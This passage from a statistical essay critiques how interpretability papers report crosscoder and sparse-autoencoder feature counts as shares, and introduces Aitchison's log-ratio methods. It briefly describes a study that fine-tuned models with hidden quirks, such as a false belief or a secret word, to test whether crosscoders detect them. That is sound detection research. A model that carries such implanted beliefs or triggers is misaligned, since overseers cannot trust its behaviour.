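| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 6 | −14.3% | −12% |
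| Information processing | 19 | 16 | −15.8% | −13% |

Here a class with an unchanged count would show a 2.8% relative increase in share, since 112/109 is 1.028. Every class moves in the same direction in counts as in shares, and the two percentage columns never differ by more than about four points, so reading these shares as counts would be only slightly wrong.

Comparing the two tables line by line is riskier. The SimPO and DPO lists each have 16 information-processing features, against 19 for the instruction-tuned model, yet the published change is +6.0% for SimPO and −13% for DPO. The entire difference comes from dividing 16 by 89 for SimPO and by 109 for DPO. Format control has a published rise under both methods, but DPO's list has two more such features than the instruction-tuned model's, and SimPO's has two fewer.

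The two DPO lists have nearly equal totals, but the counts are still small. The chi-square sum for the DPO table is about 1.5, with a p-value of about 0.96, so these two lists are even harder to tell apart than the SimPO pair. Boughorbel and colleagues write that DPO's emphasis on style "appears to come at the expense of safety", a claim based on a drop from 18 safety features to 16.

### The direct comparison

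Both breakdowns measure SimPO's effect on the instruction-tuned model indirectly. Boughorbel and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned model and the SimPO model each with the pretrained model, then compared the two lists. They had first trained a crosscoder on the instruction-tuned and SimPO models together, which compares them directly, but no features scored below the 0.1 cut-off or above the 0.9 cut-off. Most scored between 0.3 and 0.6.

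They think an instruction-tuned model probably changes only within a narrow range of behaviour when trained further in this way. On this view, SimPO adjusted the model's preferences about how to answer without creating new internal representations. On their poster, they give the use of BatchTopK as a second possible reason.

The second reason has good support. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK is biased towards shared features because it ranks features by their total benefit to both models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model scores 1.2, so it ranks above an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. A variant they tried without this bias produced more features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but the number that passed their checks did not increase, so the bias may do more good than harm when the two models differ a lot.

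The problem is worse when the difference between the two models is small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders consistently miss the features that matter after narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on one specialised kind of data. These features are rarely active and contribute little to the reconstruction, so the limited number of active slots goes to common shared features. Their alternative adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations and reserves part of the dictionary for it. They tested it on ten models deliberately given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word, and found features that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened. SimPO training uses a broad set of prompts, so it isn't narrow in quite this sense, but if its effects inside the model are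 small, a standard crosscoder could miss them in the same way.

So the null result isn't evidence that SimPO changed nothing, but it does count somewhat against the stronger reading of the breakdown, that SimPO removed three of the model's four hallucination-detection features outright. Those three should then have shown up in the direct comparison as exclusive to the instruction-tuned model, and none did. The result fits more easily with SimPO having weakened the features. A score of 0.3 means that a feature's direction is 40 per cent shorter in the SimPO model than in the instruction-tuned one. That could be a real change in how the model works, but a count of exclusive features would miss it.

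### Comparison with behaviour

Boughorbel and colleagues did look for outside confirmation, and set their percentages beside the LMArena ratings. These are the changes from the instruction-tuned model to the SimPO model, in rating points:

| LMArena category | Without style correction | With style correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +40 | +27 |
| German | +34 | +27 |
| English | +23 | +20 |
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
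| Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Maths | +10 | −12 |

Some of this agrees with the breakdown. German and Chinese improved more than the overall rating, and the linguistic class had the largest published rise. Coding and maths gained less than the overall rating, and specialised capabilities lost share. Instruction following doesn't fit, because it had the joint largest rise of any category the paper lists, but its rating rose less than the overall rating, with or without the style correction.

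Boughorbel and colleagues write that the fall in technical capabilities "is reflected in the LMArena score". This is defensible as a claim about maths and coding relative to everything else. In absolute terms, only the maths rating fell of the two, and only after style correction. The coding rating rose with or without the correction. The maths result is also unstable, since an earlier draft with the same feature percentages had the style-corrected maths rating rising by 11 points. LMArena ratings change as votes come in, and the final version uses scores from September 2025.

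Accuracy on tests with fixed answers hardly changed. Meng and colleagues report that after SimPO training, accuracy went from 87.4 to 88.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and from 72.7 to 72.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model can lose features without losing accuracy, so these results don't refute the breakdown, but they give no reason to think that SimPO damaged the model's maths.

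### What survives

The shares are correct, and so is the order of the classes. Linguistic and safety features became a larger part of the list, and specialised and error-handling features a smaller part. The ratio of safety features to specialised features rose by a factor of about 1.6. These results describe the two lists, and because the counts are small, they may not hold for another pair of crosscoders trained on the same models.

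The counts suggest a different main finding from the one in the abstract. The SimPO list is about a fifth shorter than the instruction-tuned list, half of the shortfall is in specialised capabilities, and the number of safety features is practically the same. If that pattern is real, the question is why the SimPO model has fewer features that set it apart from the pretrained model, which "enhanced safety" does not explain.

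Boughorbel and colleagues disclosed much of this, including the failed direct comparison and their reasons for changing the design. They acknowledge that they studied only two model pairs and that their analysis cannot establish a causal link between the feature differences and performance, and they call the findings "preliminary" in their poster. The counts can be recovered because they 
gave shares to two decimal places and stated the lengths of the SimPO and instruction-tuned lists. They have also released the trained crosscoders and their data, so other researchers can check the reconstructed counts against the labels and train more crosscoders on the same models to see how much the figures of 113 and 92 vary between runs.

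## Where interpretability methods fix the total in advance

Publishing counts alongside percentages shows whether the total changed, which is useful when nobody fixed the total in advance. The SimPO lists are an example, because nobody decided beforehand that they would contain 112 and 89 labelled features. Often, though, the researcher or the method sets the total before the comparison starts. The counts must then add up to that number both before and after training, so a rise in one category forces a fall in others, just as it does with percentages.

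When the method fixes the total number of features in advance, each category's count is its share multiplied by a constant. Counts and shares therefore always agree, and the counts add no information about what training did beyond what the shares provide.

### A dictionary of fixed width

Researchers choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder before training it. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on a base model and another on its tuned version, each with 24,576 features, and sorts every feature into a category. If the tuned model's autoencoder has 40 more safety features, it must have 40 fewer features across the other categories. This would happen even if the model had gained new safety-related patterns and lost nothing, because the total is fixed. The totals can differ only if the researcher leaves out dead features, which never fire.

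*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on maths problems whose answers a program can check. It includes a table of feature categories for a dictionary of this width, 24,576 features. The table compares a standard SAE with a temporal SAE at the same training step. The temporal SAE has an extra training term that keeps some features stable from one token to the next. The researchers found the token on which each feature fires most strongly, then grouped the 200 most common of these tokens into ten categories. The "not in the table" row below is the rest of the 24,576 features.

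| Category | Standard SAE | Temporal SAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keywords | 2,837 | 2,875 | +38 |
| Maths terms | 728 | 623 | −105 |
| LaTeX commands | 951 | 1,172 | +221 |
| LaTeX delimiters | 2,432 | 2,741 | +309 |
| Maths operators | 1,027 | 912 | −115 |
| Variables | 1,338 | 1,454 | +116 |
| Digits | 4,044 | 3,447 | −597 |
| Structural tokens | 217 | 989 | +772 |
| Punctuation and whitespace | 1,987 | 1,178 | −809 |
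| Other | 1,222 | 796 | −426 |
| Not in the table | 7,793 | 8,389 | +596 |
| Total | 24,576 | 24,576 | 0 |

The gains and losses each total 2,052. The number of features for structural tokens more than quadrupled even though the language model was the same, so a change of that size between two dictionaries does not prove that training changed the model.

The choice of total also affects the size of the gain. The number of features in the reasoning keywords category rose 1.3 per cent, as did their share of the dictionary. Their share of the features in the table rose 5.1 per cent, because the table covers 596 fewer features of the temporal SAE.

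The researchers used a single frozen temporal SAE to follow the model through training. This avoids comparing two dictionaries, but it also fixes the number of features in each category, so only the features' activity can change.

### A fixed number of firings

Activity has its own fixed total when the dictionary uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token. A text of $T$ tokens then produces $kT$ firings. With $k = 64$ and 1,000 tokens, that makes 64,000 firings before training and 64,000 after. If safety features fire 2,000 more times after training, features in other categories must fire 2,000 fewer times. (Some TopK dictionaries also zero any negative scores, which makes $kT$ a ceiling instead of an exact total.)

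A feature can therefore stop firing even if its score doesn't fall. Suppose $k = 2$ and the scores on some token are 5 for a safety feature, 4 for a code feature and 3 for a language feature. The safety and code features fire. If training raises the code score to 6 and the language score to 5.5, the safety feature stops firing, although its score is still 5.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this kind of displacement by rewording texts instead of retraining the model. They recorded which features of GPT-2 fired on a text and checked whether the same features fired on a paraphrase. Features closest to the cutoff failed to fire again 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it. Common features nearly always fired again, but rare ones often did not. A bigger budget made this worse because it put more features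 close to the cutoff. On average, rare features fired again 64.5 per cent of the time with $k = 32$ and 49.7 per cent with $k = 128$. The width of the dictionary made little difference. Fine-tuning also shifts the scores, so a category of mostly rare features could lose firings in this way while the model still represents its patterns as strongly as before.

BatchTopK loosens the constraint. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) gave a budget of $n \times k$ firings to a whole batch of $n$ tokens, and found that some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. Extra firings on one token still mean fewer elsewhere in the batch. After training, however, a fixed threshold replaces the budget, so the features active on one input don't depend on the rest of the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The total can then differ between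 two models, as it can with JumpReLU dictionaries. With either type, a count of firings on the same text is informative about absolute change if the researcher uses the same thresholds for both models and reports the total.

Sometimes the formula for a score brings the constraint back. The sample-difficulty researchers measured how strongly each feature is associated with reasoning, using a quantity called ReasonScore:

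$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's mean activation on a chosen list of reasoning tokens, $\mu_i^{-}$ is its mean activation on all other tokens, $H_i$ measures how evenly it fires across groups of reasoning tokens (from 0 to 1), and $\alpha$ is a constant. Both fractions are shares of a sum over all features. If a feature has $\mu_i^{+} = 2$, $\mu_i^{-} = 1$ and $H_i = 1$, and both sums are 100, its score is $0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01$. If training then strengthens other features until the sum over reasoning tokens reaches 125, the score falls by 40 per cent, to $0.016 - 0.01 = 0.006$, even though the feature itself has not changed.

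This matters for one of the study's findings, that training on hard problems suppressed the most reasoning features while also reinforcing many. The suppression may be real, but strongly reinforcing some features would by itself lower the scores of the rest. Publishing the two sums along with the scores would show how much of the drop in scores came from the denominator.

The researchers also counted features whose scores rose under only one level of difficulty, and found 35 for hard problems, 5 for easy and 4 for medium. To be counted, a feature had to be in the top 0.5 per cent of gains, which caps each count at about 123 if the percentage refers to the whole dictionary. All three counts are well below that cap, so the cap did not cause the difference between them.

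### The ratio of two norms

The relative norm, which researchers use to sort crosscoder features into shared and exclusive ones, is itself a share:

$$R_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}, \qquad R_j^{\text{tuned}} = 1 - R_j^{\text{base}}$$

The base and tuned shares sum to 1, so whenever the tuned share rises, the base share falls by the same amount. Base and tuned lengths of 1 and 3 give a base share of 0.25, and so do lengths of 0.1 and 0.3. The score that Minder and colleagues use also depends only on the ratio of the two lengths.

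Discarding the total is easier to defend here than with category counts, because the overall length is partly arbitrary. If a crosscoder halves the length of both of a feature's directions and doubles its firing strength, the reconstructions stay the same. But the ratio doesn't show how much a feature matters, since a feature that explains a large part of both models' activations can have the same relative norm as one that explains almost nothing.

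Researchers can also fix the number of features in each group in advance. Kassem and colleagues, whose crosscoder is designed for narrow fine-tuning, reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and 80 per cent for the rest. Dividing their dictionary into these two groups would therefore give 20 and 80 per cent for any pair of models. They instead rank the non-shared features by relative norm and test the top three, which can establish what those three do but not how many others there are.

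### Lists of the top features

A list of the top $N$ features has $N$ entries whether training changed the model a lot or hardly at all. If ten code features change enough to enter the list, they displace ten others, even if those others changed as much as before.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, built a comparison of four kinds of training from lists like this. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on maths word problems (GSM8K), on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), on refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and on calling software tools. The tool-calling set had 50 training examples and the others had 2,000 each. Ready-made SAEs for the original model, kept frozen, supplied the features. The procedure for a given layer is as follows:

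1. Run test examples through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract the activations. Find the main directions of this drift with singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they explain. Keep enough directions to explain 90 per cent of it, up to a maximum of 50.
2. Take 500 token activations from the original model and push each one a short way (one standard deviation) along a drift direction. A feature that switches on or off as a result has flipped.
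3. Work out the average number of flips per token for each direction. Flag the directions whose average is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If there are none, take the five with the most flips.
4. For each flagged direction, list the ten features that flip most often. GPT-5.4-mini then sorts them into persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and "collateral", which is for features unrelated to any assistant ability.

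The last step determines the totals. With the widest dictionary, which Chopra used for the main results, they are:

| Task | Directions, layer 7 | Flipped features, layer 7 | Directions, layer 22 | Flipped features, layer 22 | Ratio of flipped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Tool calling | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 3 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 |

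The model has 26 layers, so layer 7 is early and layer 22 is late. Chopra concludes from the ratio of 3.0 that safety training has an unusually large effect on early layers. But every total is ten times the number of flagged directions, so the ratio is 3.0 only because the procedure flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. A direction adds ten to the total whether it flips five features per token or five hundred. The average from step 3 would be a better measure, because nothing fixes it in advance.

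The three early directions may be an artifact of the flagging rule. Under safety training, the leading direction at layer 7 explains 89.29 per cent of the variation, just short of the 90 per cent at which step 1 stops. Three directions can all be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean only if step 1 kept at least ten, and the second to ninth would then together explain less than 0.71 per cent. Step 1 more likely kept only three. None of three numbers can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above their mean, so no direction would qualify and the fallback rule would take all three.

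Chopra also reports a measure with no fixed total, the cosine similarity between a model's feature activations before and after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means no change in direction. The similarity was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22 for the safety-trained model, and 0.894 and 0.708 for the model trained on maths problems. By this measure, safety training changed the late layer far more than the early one, and maths training changed both layers by nearly the same amounts as safety training did.

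The category percentages have the same totals underneath. These are the whole counts for layer 22, with the percentages in brackets:

| Category | GSM8K | MultiNLI | Tool calling | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 (25%) | 4 (40%) | 13 (26%) | 2 (20%) |
| Structure | 4 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 7 (14%) | 3 (30%) |
| Reasoning | 3 (15%) | 0 | 9 (18%) | 4 (40%) |
| Collateral | 3 (15%) | 3 (30%) | 6 (12%) | 1 (10%) |
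| Persona | 3 (15%) | 0 | 6 (12%) | 0 |
| Multilingual | 2 (10%) | 0 | 4 (8%) | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Code is the largest category for both GSM8K and MultiNLI, and Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts code features even when the task involves no programming. The percentages make the effect look much stronger for MultiNLI, but the counts are 5 for GSM8K and 4 for MultiNLI. Neither the counts nor the percentages can show whether fine-tuning disrupts code features more than others unless we also know what share of the features active on these texts are code features.

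In a list of ten features, each one accounts for ten percentage points, and adding one means removing another. The late-layer list for safety training contains no safety features, but some may have flipped less often than the ten listed.

The shares also depend on the width of the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, collateral features made up 17 of 40 (42.5 per cent) with about 16,000 features in the dictionary, 13 of 50 (26 per cent) with 65,000, and 6 of 50 (12 per cent) with 262,000. Training can't explain the fall, because the fine-tuned model was the same each time. Chopra suggests that wider dictionaries separate concepts that narrower ones mix together. The length of the list may also contribute, because ten features are about one in 1,600 of the narrowest dictionary but one in 26,000 of the widest, which is a much more extreme selection. The trend reversed for GSM8K at layer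 7, where the collateral share rose from 30 to 50 per cent as the dictionary widened.

### Attention weights

The model itself fixes the total in attention, the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. In a chat model such as Gemma or Llama, each token assigns a weight to itself and to every earlier token, and these weights sum to one. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and researchers often compare heads by comparing their rows of weights.

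Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, treat each row of attention weights as a composition, whose parts sum to one. Most of the weight usually goes to one token, typically the first, which researchers call the sink. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, the sink takes about 80 per cent. When its weight grows, the other tokens' weights have to shrink. An analyst can keep the sink in the row, or drop it and rescale the rest to sum to one. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that researchers rarely report which they did.

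They give an example with three heads and three tokens, where the first token is the sink. Head $p$ has weights (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), head $q$ has (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), and head $r$ has (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). Heads $p$ and $q$ both give the second token four times as much weight as the third, while $r$ does the reverse. With the sink included, cosine similarity is 0.969 between $p$ and $q$ and 0.996 between $p$ and $r$, so $r$ looks closer to $p$. Without the sink, the similarities are 1.000 and 0.471, so $q$ is closer.

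Across ten pretrained models, this choice reversed between 17 and 47 per cent of such verdicts, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Unrelated verdicts would disagree about half the time. When Papamichalis and Ruane repeated a well-known clustering of the heads in the BERT model, the groupings with and without the sink agreed little better than chance.

The sink also affects entropy, a measure of how widely a row spreads its weight. Researchers monitor it during training because very low entropy can accompany instability. If $s$ is the sink's weight and $\pi$ is the row of other weights after rescaling, then

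$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1 - s)\,H(\pi)$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. Take a row of 64 tokens in which the 63 other tokens always have equal weights. As the sink grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls from 2.76 to 0.74, although attention to the other tokens has not become any more selective. In five Pythia models of increasing size, Papamichalis and Ruane found that 30, 53, 70, 95 and 79 per cent of the fall in entropy during training did not come from a fall in $H(\pi)$. This was an exploratory analysis. They had predicted that a related measure of how the other weights are spread would stay roughly flat, and it changed by more than half in the three smallest models.

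Dropping the sink isn't always right. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20 per cent of heads that looked most redundant and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose from 15.3 to about 2,094 when they chose the heads with the sink included, but only to 70.5 when they left it out. In Pythia 1.4B, perplexity rose from 20.4 to just 33.4 with the sink included, but to 593 without it. They looked for a rule to predict which choice suits a model, but when they tried it on three new models, it was right once, wrong once and inconclusive once.

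Compositional methods suit attention because log-ratios are already part of the model's arithmetic. For each position $j$ the model computes a raw score $z_j$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, takes the logarithm and subtracts the average over the row, which cancels the denominator:

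$$z_j - \bar{z} = \log p_j - \overline{\log p} = \log\frac{p_j}{g(p)}$$

Here $g(p)$ is the geometric mean of the weights. The right-hand side is the centred log-ratio, a standard transformation for compositions. For example, logits of 3, 1 and −1 give weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The centred logits and the centred log-ratios of the weights are both 2, 0 and −2. These centred values sum to zero in every row, so if one position's value rises, the others must fall by the same amount in total.

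Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the attention weights unchanged, as would adding any other constant. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* that this holds for any model that turns logits into probabilities with softmax, so it also applies to next-token predictions. An analyst who sees only the attention weights therefore loses no information that affects how the head distributes its attention.

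## Log-ratios and what they can recover

Converting counts to proportions discards the total but keeps the ratio between any two categories. If a list has 18 safety features and 32 features for specialised capabilities, their ratio is 0.5625 whether you divide the counts or the percentages. It stays 0.5625 if you leave linguistic features out of the table. Aitchison built a branch of statistics on this fact. He presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982 and expanded it into a book in 1986.

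Part of Aitchison's problem was that many standard methods assume values that can go arbitrarily far up or down, whereas shares stay between 0 and 1 and have to sum to one. *40 years after Aitchison's article "The statistical analysis of compositional data"* (Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues, 2023) traces his solution to an 1879 paper in which McAlister treated the logarithms of strictly positive quantities as normally distributed. Aitchison did the same with the logarithms of ratios between shares, and checked the fit on 20 data sets.

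The approach rests on two requirements. One is scale invariance, which means that multiplying every part by the same positive number $\alpha$ must leave the result unchanged:

$$f(\alpha x_1, \dots, \alpha x_D) = f(x_1, \dots, x_D)$$

Counts, percentages and fractions then give the same answer. Setting $\alpha = 1/x_D$ shows that such a result can depend only on the ratios $x_1/x_D, x_2/x_D$ and so on. *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* quotes Aitchison's statement, from his 1986 book, that a composition "provides information only about relative values".

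The other requirement, subcompositional coherence, is that two scientists who measure overlapping sets of parts should reach the same conclusions about the parts they have in common. Shares fail this test. Suppose one team sorts the features from the SimPO study into all seven classes, and another looks only at safety and specialised capabilities. Using the whole-number counts that the published percentages imply, the first team finds that the safety share rose from 16.1 to 21.3 per cent, and the second that it rose from 36 to 47.5 per cent. But both find that the ratio of safety to specialised features rose from 0.56 to 0.90. Correlations between shares also fail the test, as the correlation between lanthanum and yttrium did in the Northern Irish soil survey.

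Ratios are easier to work with as logarithms, because swapping the two parts then only changes the sign. With natural logarithms, which the rest of this section uses, a doubling is +0.69 and a halving is −0.69. More generally, any sum $a_1 \log x_1 + \dots + a_D \log x_D$ is scale invariant if its coefficients add to zero, because multiplying every part by $\alpha$ adds $\log \alpha$ times the sum of the coefficients. Statisticians call such a sum a log-contrast, and all the transformations below consist of log-contrasts.

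### One class against another

The simplest is the pairwise log-ratio, $\log(x_i/x_j)$. For safety against specialised capabilities, the change from the instruction-tuned list to the SimPO list is

$$\log\frac{19}{21} - \log\frac{18}{32} = -0.100 + 0.575 = 0.475$$

So the ratio grew by a factor of $e^{0.475}$, or about 1.6. The percentages that Boughorbel and colleagues published are enough to calculate this factor, since 1.328 divided by 0.826 is also about 1.6.

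The uncertainty is another matter, because it depends on the counts. If each count behaves like an independent random count, its logarithm has a variance of about one over the count. Adding the four variances gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{19} + \frac{1}{21}} \approx 0.43$$

The 95 per cent interval for the factor runs from about 0.7 to 3.8, so the data are compatible with a fall in the ratio as well as a large rise. With the same proportions, the lists would need to be a little over three times as long, around 350 and 280 features, for the interval to exclude 1. They would probably need to be longer still, because similar features tend to rise and fall together.

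A pairwise log-ratio works best for a comparison the researcher chose beforehand, because seven classes form 21 pairs and it would be easy to search them for the most impressive one. Here, that pair is linguistic capabilities and error handling, whose counts went from 7 and 7 to 8 and 4. The ratio doubled, but the interval for the change runs from a factor of 0.4 to almost 10.

The variance of a log-ratio can also replace the misleading correlations between shares. A variance near zero across a series of samples means that the two parts stay in nearly constant proportion. In the same soil survey, Greenacre and colleagues found a variance of 0.0062 for samarium against ytterbium and 5.06 for bromine against neodymium.

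The log-ratio of two categories can have a low variance even if the model doesn't learn them together. In the invented example with four checkpoints, the safety and language counts have zero correlation, yet the variance of their log-ratio is only 0.013. The ratio is steady because neither count varies much. The safety count stays between 18 and 22, and the language count stays between 38 and 42.

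### A common denominator

To describe a whole table, an analyst can compare every part with the same one. This is the additive log-ratio (alr):

$$\text{alr}_i(x) = \log\frac{x_i}{x_D}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, D-1$$

Any part can serve as the denominator. The $D-1$ values contain all the information in the shares, and each involves only two parts, so they are easy to explain. The common mistake is to read them as changes in the numerator. Here are the changes in the SimPO table with two different denominators:

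| Class | Relative to specialised | Relative to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | +0.55 | +0.08 |
| Safety and content moderation | +0.48 | 0 |
| Information processing | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Format and structure control | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| User interaction management | +0.05 | −0.43 |
| Specialised capabilities | 0 | −0.48 |
| Error handling and quality control | −0.14 | −0.61 |

Five of the other six classes went up relative to specialised capabilities, but five of the other six went down relative to safety. The two columns differ by 0.475 in every row and both are correct, but a reader who forgot the denominator would draw opposite conclusions from them about what SimPO did.

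Several statisticians who discussed Aitchison's 1982 paper objected that this transformation treats one part differently from the rest. In his reply, Aitchison suggested a symmetrical alternative, which he developed in a 1983 paper.

### Comparison with the average class

That alternative is the centred log-ratio (clr), the transformation that links attention weights to a model's logits. It divides each part by the geometric mean of all the parts:

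$$\text{clr}_i(x) = \log\frac{x_i}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_D)^{1/D}$$

This is also the average of the part's log-ratios with every part in the table, itself included. For the SimPO classes, the changes are:

| Class | Count before and after | Log change in count | Change in clr | Standard error of clr change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7, 8 | +0.13 | +0.35 | 0.47 |
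| Safety and content moderation | 18, 19 | +0.05 | +0.27 | 0.32 |
| Information processing | 19, 16 | −0.17 | +0.05 | 0.33 |
| Format and structure control | 12, 10 | −0.18 | +0.04 | 0.40 |
| User interaction management | 16, 11 | −0.37 | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Specialised capabilities | 32, 21 | −0.42 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Error handling and quality control | 7, 4 | −0.56 | −0.34 | 0.55 |

The clr changes sum to zero, apart from rounding. A positive value means that a class grew more, or shrank less, than the average class, as measured by the geometric mean. In this table that average fell by about a fifth, so a class could lose features and still have a positive value. This happened to information processing, which lost three features, and format control, which lost two. None of the seven changes is as large as its standard error.

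The clr values changed by almost the same amount as the logs of the published percentages. The safety share rose by 32.8 per cent, or 0.28 on a log scale, and its clr value rose by 0.27. The two are close because the geometric mean of the class counts fell by almost the same factor as the total. Replacing the percentages with clr values to remove the effect of the shorter list would therefore change the results very little.

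*Flexible non-parametric regression models for compositional data* (2020) points out that the clr replaces the constraint that shares sum to one with the constraint that values sum to zero. Correlations between clr values therefore have the same negative bias as correlations between shares.

Individual clr values also fail the test of coherence, because the average depends on which classes are in the table. Leaving out error handling changes information processing from +0.05 to −0.01 and format control from +0.04 to −0.02, so both go from above-average to below-average growth with no change in their counts. Splitting or merging classes has a similar effect. The difference between any two clr values does not depend on which other classes are included, because the geometric mean cancels. For example, safety minus specialised is 0.475 with or without error handling.

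So the clr works well for storing a table, though not for describing one class. Because it contains all the pairwise log-ratios, it is useful for methods that use the whole composition, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which samples vary.

### Distances and balances

Those methods need a measure of how far apart two compositions are. The Aitchison distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between their clr values:

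$$d_A(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\text{clr}_i(x) - \text{clr}_i(y)\big)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i<j} \left(\log\frac{x_i}{x_j} - \log\frac{y_i}{y_j}\right)^2}$$

The second form shows that it weights every pair of parts equally. One could use it to find which checkpoints have the most similar mix of features, or at which layer training changed the mix most.

The distance between the SimPO and instruction-tuned lists is 0.62. Linguistic capabilities and error handling account for 63 per cent of the squared distance, though they contain only 13 per cent of the classified features, because a class that goes from 7 features to 4 counts as much as one that goes from 700 to 400. With counts this small, the distance mostly measures noise. If both lists were random draws from the same mix of features, the squared distance would average about 1.1, which is larger than the actual 0.38.

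Additive log-ratios don't reproduce this distance. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.82 with specialised capabilities as the denominator and 0.95 with safety. The clr is isometric, meaning it preserves distances, but its $D$ values sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. Some methods fail when one variable is an exact combination of the others. *Isometric Logratio Transformations for Compositional Data Analysis* (Egozcue, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, 2003) offered a transformation that preserves distances without this redundancy. The isometric log-ratio (ilr) describes a composition with $D-1$ coordinates at right angles to one another, like the axes of a graph.

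The usual way to construct them is to divide the parts into two groups, divide each group in two again, and continue until every part stands alone. Each split produces one coordinate, called a balance. For groups $R$ and $S$ with $r$ and $s$ parts, it is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{rs}{r+s}}\;\log\frac{g(x_R)}{g(x_S)}$$

where $g(x_R)$ and $g(x_S)$ are the geometric means of the parts in each group. The square root keeps the distances right. Seven classes need six splits, and there are 10,395 ways to choose them. All of them give the same distance of 0.62, but the individual balances differ. For the 22 chemical parts in a set of kimberlite samples, *GeoCoDA* (2023) counts over two million ways to make just the first split.

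The name "balance" suggests a comparison of two groups' combined sizes, which is wrong. Suppose someone puts safety and error handling in one group, and information processing and format control in the other:

| | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of summed counts | 25/31 = 0.81 | 23/26 = 0.88 | +10% |
| Ratio of geometric means | 11.2/15.1 = 0.74 | 8.7/12.6 = 0.69 | −7% |

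The first group gained in total but lost on the balance because the geometric mean gives error handling as much influence as safety, so error handling's fall from 7 to 4 outweighs the other changes. Greenacre and Grunsky (2021), in *A comparison of isometric and amalgamation logratio balances in compositional data analysis*, criticize balances in general for being too strongly affected by parts with small values. For questions about groups, the log-ratio of the sums is usually the better choice.

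### What remains unknown

None of these transformations recovers the missing total. The clr version of the earlier identity makes this plain. With $n$ and $n'$ as the lists of counts before and after training,

$$\log\frac{n_i'}{n_i} = \big(\text{clr}_i(n') - \text{clr}_i(n)\big) + \log\frac{g(n')}{g(n)}$$

The clr replaces one unknown, the change in the total, with another, the change in the geometric mean of the counts. We can't calculate either from shares alone. In the SimPO table, the change in the geometric mean is −0.22, which we know only because the percentages and list lengths happen to be enough to recover the counts. Anyone who reads a clr change as a change in count is assuming, usually without noticing, that the geometric mean stayed the same.

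*Scale Reliant Inference* (2022) warns against treating scale invariance as a guarantee of rigour, because a scale-invariant calculation can still be unsuitable if the question depends on scale. Whether training added safety features depends on scale, but whether safety features became more common relative to specialised ones does not.

Even a precise answer to the second question leaves the first one open, because a ratio also rises when its denominator falls. The counts show that most of the rise between these two lists came from the denominator. Of the 0.475 increase in the log-ratio, 0.054 comes from the extra safety feature and 0.421 from the loss of eleven specialised ones. The log-ratio alone can't separate these two contributions, so finding that safety grew relative to specialised capabilities does not establish that safety itself grew.

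### The dispute over isometry

Statisticians broadly agree on that limit. They disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which log-ratios to use.

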